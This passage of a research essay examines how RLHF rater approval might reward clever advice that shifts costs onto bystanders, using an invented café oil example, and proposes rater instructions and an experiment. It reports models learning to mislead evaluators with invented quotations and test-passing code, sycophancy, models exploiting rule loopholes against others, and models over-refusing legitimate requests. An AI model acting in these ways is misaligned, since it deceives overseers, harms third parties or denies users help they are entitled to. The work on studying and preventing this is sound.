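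All the study's users were simulated, the effect varied considerably between training runs, and most of the experiments used one small model. In a partial repeat with a Llama model, endorsement also rose by 6 points in one run without validation-seekers, so the mix of users didn't explain everything there. Five of six comparable empathetic models from other teams endorsed at-fault posters more than their base models did, but those models differ from their base models in many ways.

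The at-fault posters had presumably harmed other people, which makes the study closer to the café case than a study of factual mistakes would be. But the model was judging things that had already happened, and it didn't have to invent anything clever.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people as evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, then asked people to judge 250 answers from before the training and 250 from after it. The 35 people who judged the reading task had three minutes for each answer, and the 10 programming students who judged the programs had ten minutes.

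| Task and reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. In programming, it wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests people tried but failed others.

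The reading results have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models never saw the stories, so training could reward answers only for sounding convincing, not for being correct.

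Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer language model that could handle the length and reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators.

The original researchers defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They point out that many companies cut long texts to save computing power and real raters don't have time to check long articles either. But the 2024 paper didn't mention these restrictions, and many readers took its results to describe ordinary RLHF.

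The critics' repair is relevant here because the café's rater has the same problem as the reward model that never saw the story. If the rater is told nothing about the shared drain, approval can't depend on what happens there. The parallel isn't perfect, though. When the critics withheld the story again but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. Withholding the story removed the incentive to be right but didn't necessarily make the model worse.

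The programming result is better supported. The critics found shortened problem descriptions there too, but would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect. The reward in that task checked each program with only the two easiest tests, so a program could fail in every other situation without losing any reward. A reward based on the café owner's satisfaction has much the same gap, because it covers the owner's pipe but not the rest of the drain.

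### Small rewards in real products

Training on approval has already affected ChatGPT's users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

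Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response. Its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. A developer that doesn't test whether a model pushes risk onto bystanders could miss that behaviour in the same way, particularly because the bystanders wouldn't be among the users trying the model.

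In a stranger example, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1, and the habit grew over several generations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces it to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally gave high rewards to metaphors about such creatures. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with that personality switched off as with it on.

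Nobody had set out to reward mentions of goblins, and a single mention did no harm. People eventually noticed the pattern because the word is so odd. Advice that would slightly overload a neighbour's drain is harder to notice because it contains no such giveaway word.

### Does the model have to think of the trick first?

Training can only reward answers that the model produces. If the café model recommended the soap trick once in a thousand answers instead of once in ten, the same reward gap would raise its share to only 0.7% at a β of 0.1, or 5% at 0.05. Shapira and colleagues similarly found that the amplification of sycophancy almost disappears when the model rarely agrees with the user's mistake before training.

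A model that rarely behaves harmfully can still learn to do so more often through training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct behaved well in nearly all the conversations before Williams and colleagues trained it, but it picked up harmful behaviour within a few rounds. With enough conversations, even rare answers get rated, and each round of training makes the highly rated ones a little more common in the next.

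*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* provides the best evidence that models can find self-serving readings of a rule. In one experiment, the researchers told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately, it always identified that the user wanted more than one, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The price of the objects made little difference.

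Another experiment used rules with an ambiguous mix of "and" and "or", as in a tax law that applies to people who live in Texas and are married or have given to charity. The researchers swapped the tax rates to see whether a model would change its reading to suit its client. Several of the stronger models sometimes did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often among the commercial models, but still far from every time. Some models trained for long reasoning hardly exploited the loopholes.

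The tax case comes closest to the café because the client's saving is the treasury's loss. Most of the larger models didn't treat it as a loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each picked the higher tax as the government's preference in fewer than 40% of cases, and some models argued that high taxes can shrink the economy and reduce revenue. That argument may be sincere, but it is also convenient for a tax adviser, much as it is convenient for the café's rater to assume that the landlord's pipes are adequate.

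These models had instructions to pursue a goal that conflicted with the other person's wishes. An ordinary chat model has no such instruction, but a user can easily supply one by asking for the cheapest way to get rid of some oil. Current models are also far more capable than the ones in the study, so they can probably come up with soap tricks. No known study has measured how often they offer one without encouragement.

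### What could hold the lean in check

Developers also train on signals other than raters' approval. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and agreement with its written rules among its reward signals, alongside whether users like an answer. In the café example, a separate penalty of 0.3 points for harming a third party would turn the trick's lead of 0.20 into a deficit of 0.10, and training would then reduce its share from 10% to about 4% at a β of 0.1. Another part of the reward can easily outweigh raters' slight preference for such solutions if it can detect the harm.

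Detection is the difficult part. If the penalty caught only half of the cost-shifting answers, their share would still rise to about 30%, and nearly all of them would be the kind it misses. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing a bad behaviour. In the simple café example, that penalty equals the 0.20-point gap. They didn't test it in training, and they warn that a model may learn to exploit a detector's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested their own penalties on endorsement, and the results varied between training runs.

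Safety training might also prevent the habit from forming. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, researchers trained versions of a model to follow written rules, then rewarded them for breaking one by answering harmful requests in a particular format. Halfway through, the rule-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model, but by the end their rate was almost as high as the original's. Continuing to reward rule-following on other requests limited the rate to 65%. In 92% of their harmful answers, the rule-trained models first reasoned that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

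That experiment rewarded rule-breaking directly and consistently, which is a much stronger incentive than winning 55% of comparisons. The same applies to the simulated users who rewarded encouragement to steal. Safety training that fails under such strong incentives could still hold under a weak one, especially since the models in most of these experiments were small.

None of the experiments trained a model on clever cost-shifting or varied how clever an answer was. They concern flattery, lies about bookings, excuses for past behaviour and wrong answers that sound right. They make it plausible that training would amplify a shared preference for soap tricks if raters had one, but they provide no evidence that raters do. The direction of the effect in the café example depends on whether more than 40% of raters think of the drain, and that percentage was made up.

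A model with good safety training would probably refuse to help someone flood a neighbour on purpose. The café owner's request gives it no such reason to refuse. The owner only wants to get rid of some oil, and the soap does clear the café's own pipe, so it would be easy to argue that the rules don't apply.

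## Rater instructions: what they say now and what could work better

In the invented café example, the soap trick spread because only 30% of raters thought of the shared drain. If new instructions raised that share to 60%, the trick would win 40% of comparisons instead of 55%, and training would make it rarer. New instructions also cost less than a new training method, so they are a sensible place to start.

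Companies rarely publish their current instructions for paid raters. The best-documented instructions date from 2022, although OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents about how their models should behave.

### What raters were told

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the contractors labelled training data, they put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model therefore learned from a standard that favoured the user. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told the contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness instead.

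The evaluation instructions counted property damage as harm, which would include a flooded basement. But they let raters prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly more harmful, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. A rater could easily decide that the soap trick fit that description. In borderline cases, contractors had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from an assistant who was helping them with the task. To answer that, a rater has to imagine being the café owner, and people who imagine being the user tend to prefer answers that favor the user.

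Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, so raters didn't have to make this trade-off. But that meant leaving harm out of the instructions for ordinary requests like the café owner's.

DeepMind asked raters narrower questions for its chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divided good conduct into 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human. Raters tried to trick the chatbot into breaking a particular rule, then judged whether it had. The researchers used these judgments to train a model that predicts rule-breaking, separate from the one that predicts which answer people prefer. After training, Sparrow broke the rules in 8% of such attempts, about a third as often as the chatbot it was built from.

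A similar rule for the café might be "Don't recommend moving the user's costs onto people who haven't agreed to bear them." A rater who only has to check for that can't let the soap trick's savings make up for its risk. But this rule is harder to apply than one against pretending to be human, which a rater can usually check from the text alone. To see that the soap trick breaks the café rule, the rater has to know what happens in the pipe.

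### What models are told

Anthropic and OpenAI use their published documents to train models, and AI graders can apply them too. When OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec in 2024, it also planned to give the document to data labelers as a guide.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people Claude acts for, called principals, from those "whose interests Claude should give weight to", such as third parties. Helpfulness usually means helpfulness to principals, so a grader who scored only helpfulness could give the soap trick full marks. Concern for the neighbours comes under ethics instead, which ranks above helpfulness when the two conflict, although Claude is supposed to weigh them together and not apply the ranking mechanically. The constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes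 that protect other people, which fits the shared drain well.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says a model should consider the likely wishes of third parties, among others, when it interprets an instruction. It also asks models to favour approaches that are "minimally disruptive — to the user, as well as non-users", but that passage is about the model's own actions, such as sending emails or deleting files. The closest rule for advice requires models to disclose possible side effects, especially ones that the request doesn't make obvious. A model that followed it would mention the shared drain. However, users and developers can switch this rule off with an explicit instruction.

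A stricter rule, which nobody can override, forbids detailed steps for activities that "could harm people or property". Read literally, it would rule out the soap trick, but also advice on felling a tree near a fence.

Other passages discourage moral commentary. OpenAI doesn't want its models "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and its examples treat ethical questions as the wrong response to a request for a tobacco company's business plan. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

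A rater who applied this guidance to the café might wonder whether a warning about the drain counts as disclosure or preaching. Saying that fat will set in the shared pipe states a fact about the advice, so it should count as disclosure, while a paragraph on being a good neighbour would be closer to preaching. OpenAI has revised the Spec since that version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that dealt with teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, among other things, but they don't mention any change about third parties.

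### Telling raters to ignore cleverness

It might not help much for a developer to add a line such as "Don't let a clever idea distract you from the harm it does." Participants in the malware study already agreed with that in principle, and there was some sign that they leaned towards the ingenious version anyway.

Research on the halo effect gives a more direct reason for doubt. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance and accent more appealing, though he looked and sounded much the same in both. They denied that liking him had affected those ratings. In *The Halo Effect Revisited: Forewarned Is Not Forearmed*, Wetzel, Wilson and Kort (1981) warned students about the effect in advance, but the warning didn't eliminate it.

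To correct for a bias, people need to know roughly how large it is, and a rater can't tell how much of their liking for the soap trick comes from its cleverness. Some raters would correct too little, and others would correct so much that they mark down the answer about the biodiesel maker, which is clever and hurts nobody. The warning also wouldn't help raters who never think of the drain and so don't see any harm.

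### Naming who pays before judging

Raters could instead write down who might bear a cost before they choose. The drug-price experiments and the laboratory markets suggest that people give more weight to things they have just had to think about, although neither involved rating advice.

A blank box for naming who might be harmed doesn't help raters who lack the relevant knowledge, though. A rater who thinks soap dissolves fat permanently will write "nobody" and pick the trick. Other raters may feel obliged to fill in the box and invent unlikely victims. Developers could reduce both problems by giving raters the relevant facts, accepting "nobody" as an answer, and including some comparisons where an expert has already identified who would be harmed.

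If the extra step took one minute per comparison, it would also add nearly 1,700 hours of work to 100,000 comparisons. A developer could save most of that time by using the longer form only for practical advice that might affect other people. But a model or a person would then have to spot those requests, and could easily miss one about fryer oil.

### Scoring ingenuity and cost separately

When raters only choose between two answers, that one choice combines everything they noticed. If they score each quality separately, they can give the soap trick a high score for ingenuity and still record the risk to the neighbours.

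Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did something similar in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers judged separately which answer was more helpful and which was less harmful. The researchers trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit. The penalty for harm increased whenever the average rose above that limit. They report that the finished model was more helpful and less harmful than the one they started with.

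Because the limit applied to the average, a model could give some harmful advice and still stay within it if the rest was safe enough. The method also depends on raters keeping their two judgments separate, which the outsiders who scored chats with recommendation systems often failed to do.

Using different raters for each score would be safer. One group could judge how useful and clever the answer is, while another judges only whether it shifts risk onto someone else. Instead of the answer itself, the second group could read a flat summary of what the owner would do, such as "pours the oil into the shared drain with hot water and soap", which would remove much of the answer's appeal. No known study has tried this with advice that shifts risk onto others.

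Separate scores also force the developer to decide how much usefulness would justify a given risk to other people. With ordinary preference data, raters set that tradeoff through thousands of individual choices, without anyone having to state it.

### Showing what happens next

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had evaluators rate advice after seeing a language model's simulation of what would happen if the user followed it. If a shopper instead rates an assistant's advice before buying, the assistant can earn approval by making a product sound better than it is. The researchers tested the method on advice about products, restaurants and online courses. Models trained this way served users' real goals better than models trained with ordinary RLHF, and people who tried them were more satisfied.

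In the café case, a simulation that followed only the owner would show the oil gone, the sink running freely and the collector's fee saved, so hindsight would make the soap trick look even better. The simulation would have to follow the neighbours too, for long enough for the fat to build up.

It would also have to deal with rare harms. If the chance of a blockage is 1% each year, raters would see dry basements at the end of 99 out of 100 simulated years. Showing them the results for 1,000 cafés at once would solve this.

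Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the model that gave the advice also simulates the outcomes. That may be true when the model has accurate information about a product's faults but its advice plays them down. If the advice was based on a mistake, such as the idea that soap keeps fat liquid, the simulation will contain the same mistake.

### Judging from somewhere else

Raters could also judge each answer as though they were the person who might be harmed. If imagining themselves as the user makes raters favour the user, imagining themselves as a neighbour might make them favour the neighbour. But the neighbours gain nothing from the owner's savings, so a rater who considered only their side would reject any answer that carried even a slight risk to the neighbours.

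The philosopher John Rawls suggested that people could consider everyone at once by choosing rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society they will occupy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, with 2,508 people in five studies. Each participant belonged to a group that harvested trees, some members from better land than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help whoever could gain the most or whoever was worst off.

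People who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst off more often than people who did. Those who didn't know were also more likely to explain their choice in terms of fairness, and to stand by it after they learned their position and had a selfish reason to change their minds. Differences in attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain the result.

This is good evidence that the veil changes which rules people choose for an AI, but the veil might not protect the café's neighbours. Suppose the collector charges $360 a year, the soap costs $20, and the risk of a blockage costs the neighbours a total of $50 a year on average, or $5 each. Someone with an equal chance of being the owner or any of the ten neighbours would lose less on average with the soap trick. Even a rater who wanted to protect the worst off might pick the trick, since an owner who pays $360 loses far more than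 a neighbour who loses $5 on average. A rater who thinks about the year the basement floods might reject it.

Behind the veil, raters also don't know whose oil it is. Most people would probably say that the owner should pay to get rid of it, even if it would cost the neighbours less to bear the risk, or that the owner should at least ask them first. Raters can't reach that conclusion without knowing who owns the oil.

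### Counting the votes differently

Even raters who notice the harm may be outvoted, because RLHF counts raters' choices, not how much each person stands to lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as answering each request by picking a rater at random and doing whatever that rater would choose.

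Suppose nine café owners each gain $10 from the soap trick and one neighbour loses $200. If all ten rate the answers according to their own interests, the random-rater system recommends the trick 90% of the time, although it costs the neighbour more than twice what the owners gain in total. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that there is no limit to how badly such a system can do compared with the best option. The worst cases have this pattern, with many weak preferences on one side and a few strong ones on the other. They didn't find the pattern in the four datasets they examined, but the dataset on AI answers recorded only which replies people preferred, not what later happened to anyone else.

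Their remedy, a cap on harm, works by setting a floor for each person's welfare and giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise end up below it:

effective weight of person n = w_n + η_n

Here w_n is the person's ordinary weight, and η_n is zero unless the floor is needed to protect them. When the researchers applied this to 2,387 people who had rated answers for the Community Alignment dataset, nobody fell below the floor, whereas ordinary RLHF left some of them worse off than random choices would have. Average welfare fell as the floor rose, mainly because protecting a few people with unusual preferences meant large losses for others.

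The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a floor of zero only ensures that each person does at least as well as if the model tossed a coin between the two answers. If the café's request were the only one, the model could still recommend the soap trick half the time. With many requests, a neighbour could lose a basement and still stay above the floor because of gains from other requests.

The floors also protect only the raters, so a developer would have to recruit people who share drains with cafés in order to protect them. Café owners and neighbours would then both have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when raters choose with some randomness, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, they can pull the model further towards their own wishes by choosing more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to.

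### A sample instruction

Naming who pays and scoring the cost separately need no new mathematics, so a developer could put them straight onto a rating form:

> 1. Before you compare the answers, list anyone besides the user who could lose money, time, property or safety if 1,000 users followed each one. Look up anything you don't understand. Write "nobody" if that is true.
> 2. Count a loss only if it was the user's to bear and the answer moves it, or the risk of it, onto someone who hasn't agreed to that. Ignore fair competition, trivial inconvenience and the loss of something a person had no right to.
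> 3. Score each answer from 1 to 7 for usefulness to the user and, separately, from 1 to 7 for ingenuity. Then score the loss or risk it moves onto others from 0 (none) to 3 (serious).
> 4. Choose the better answer. But if one answer scores 2 or 3 on the last scale and the other scores 0 or 1 and solves the problem reasonably well, choose the one with the lower score. If both score 2 or 3, mark the pair "neither". Don't mark an answer down for mentioning a real risk.

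A careful rater might score four answers to the café owner like this:

| Answer | Who else could lose | Usefulness | Ingenuity | Moved cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap trick | Neighbours on the shared drain | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Tip the oil down the sink | Neighbours on the shared drain | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Licensed collector | Nobody | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Biodiesel maker who collects it for free | Nobody | 7 | 5 | 0 |

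The soap trick scores higher than the collector for both usefulness and ingenuity, but the collector still wins under step 4. The biodiesel maker beats them both, so the instruction doesn't penalize cleverness. If the building had a trap that caught the fat, the burden the soap trick shifts to others would fall to 0, and it could fairly beat the collector.

The "neither" option keeps the soap trick from winning just because the other answer was to pour the oil down the sink. If a rater chooses "neither", the developer could ask the model for a better answer.

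Thinking about 1,000 users makes it harder for raters to dismiss the harm as something that will probably never happen. It doesn't make the trick any worse relative to its benefits, because the savings multiply along with the floods. Raters will still disagree about scores of 1 and 2, so a developer would need to give them worked examples of each.

### Too much concern for bystanders

Almost everything people do affects someone else. A driver who takes the last parking space, for example, leaves the next driver without one. If raters marked answers down for every such effect, models would learn to hedge or refuse ordinary requests. Anthropic considers this a real drawback, and Askell and colleagues write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

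Some people also have good reason to avoid a burden that a rule puts on them. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examines how models respond when users want help breaking rules that don't deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. The researchers used an AI model to write 1,290 requests about rules from landlords, employers, governments and other authorities. In most requests, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from someone with no right to impose it, was applied unfairly, or warranted an exception. The rest involved fair rules, for comparison. The researchers then collected answers from 18 model versions in seven families.

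The models failed to help with 75.4% of the requests about rules that didn't deserve obedience. This figure includes replies that offered sympathy or legal alternatives but not the help the user asked for. Even when a request didn't call for knowledge that other people could use to cause harm, the models failed to help 59.6% of the time.

| Model | Helped when the rule didn't deserve obedience | Helped when the rule was fair |
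|---|---|---|
| All models, average | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| Grok-4 | 58.0% | 33.5% |

The GPT-5.4 models helped with only about 8–11% of requests about bad rules. Grok-4 helped far more often, but it also helped many users get around rules that protect other people. Pattison and colleagues conclude that making models more permissive wouldn't be enough. But a developer who measured only how often a model protects bystanders would miss unnecessary refusals, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

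Another AI model judged the replies, and two human reviewers agreed closely with it about which ones helped. The judge found that when a rule was flawed, models considered the flaw in 57.5% of cases, but then usually declined to help anyway. The reviewers thought the judge gave models too much credit for considering the flaw. Still, the result is a warning about asking raters to write down their reasons, since writing down a good reason doesn't guarantee acting on it.

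The study doesn't show why models refuse. Raters who worry too much about third parties are one possible cause, but legal caution and safety training are at least as likely. The study also included only injustices that an AI judge rated as obvious, and real disputes between tenants and landlords are often less clear.

These cases expose a weakness in the rough test for shifting a cost, which is whether a solution would still appeal if the user had to bear the cost. Suppose a tenant finds a way out of an unlawful fee. The landlord loses the money, and the tenant would gain nothing if they had to make up the loss. A rater using the rough test would therefore count this as shifting a cost, although the tenant never owed the fee. To prevent this mistake, step 2 of the sample instruction has raters ask who should have borne the cost.

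### A direct test

The same four kinds of answer would make a good experiment: a clever one and a plain one that push risk onto bystanders, and a clever one and a plain one that don't. Researchers would write all four for each of perhaps 40 everyday requests, because a result from the fryer oil request alone might not hold for other requests. Each rater would then compare pairs of answers without knowing what the study was about.

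| Pair | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Soap trick and collector | Whether clever cost-shifting beats dull honesty |
| Sink and collector | The penalty for shifting a cost in a plain way |
| Soap trick and biodiesel maker | The penalty for shifting a cost in a clever way |

Suppose the collector beat the sink in 80% of comparisons, while the biodiesel maker beat the soap trick in 65%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the penalty for shifting a cost would be 1.39 points for the plain answer and 0.62 for the clever one, so cleverness would have removed more than half of the penalty. A fair comparison would need answers that match in length, tone and price to the user. Otherwise the soap trick might do well against the collector only because it is cheap. Other people would also need to confirm beforehand that the clever answers seem clever.

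The researchers would randomly assign raters to four groups. The first would get the old instruction, which is to choose the answer that is more helpful to the user, and the second would get the new one, the sample above. The third would get the old instruction with only the warning about cleverness added, to test whether the warning helps. The fourth would get an instruction as long and demanding as the new one but about grammar and clarity, because any task that slows raters down might make them more careful. Raters in all four groups could mark "neither", so that option alone couldn't explain a difference between groups.

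If raters had no preference between the soap trick and the collector, each would win about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons. But comparisons by the same rater aren't independent, because someone who misses one drain will probably miss others. If each rater makes 20 comparisons and the correlation between them is 0.05, the number needed rises to:

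780 × (1 + 19 × 0.05) ≈ 1,530

That is about 77 raters for one pair under one instruction. Testing whether a new instruction works means comparing two groups. Detecting a fall from 55% to 50% would take about 3,050 comparisons in each group, while detecting a fall from 55% to 40% would take only about 340. These figures are minimums because comparisons about the same request will resemble each other, and "neither" answers would raise them further.

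To check for overcorrection, some raters would see harmless versions of the requests, such as one in which a trap catches the fat, and others would see requests to get around an unjust rule. With a good instruction, raters should choose the soap trick less often when the neighbours share the drain, but about as often as before when the trap protects them. If they chose it just as rarely with the trap in place, the instruction would have made them distrust clever advice whether or not it harmed anyone else.
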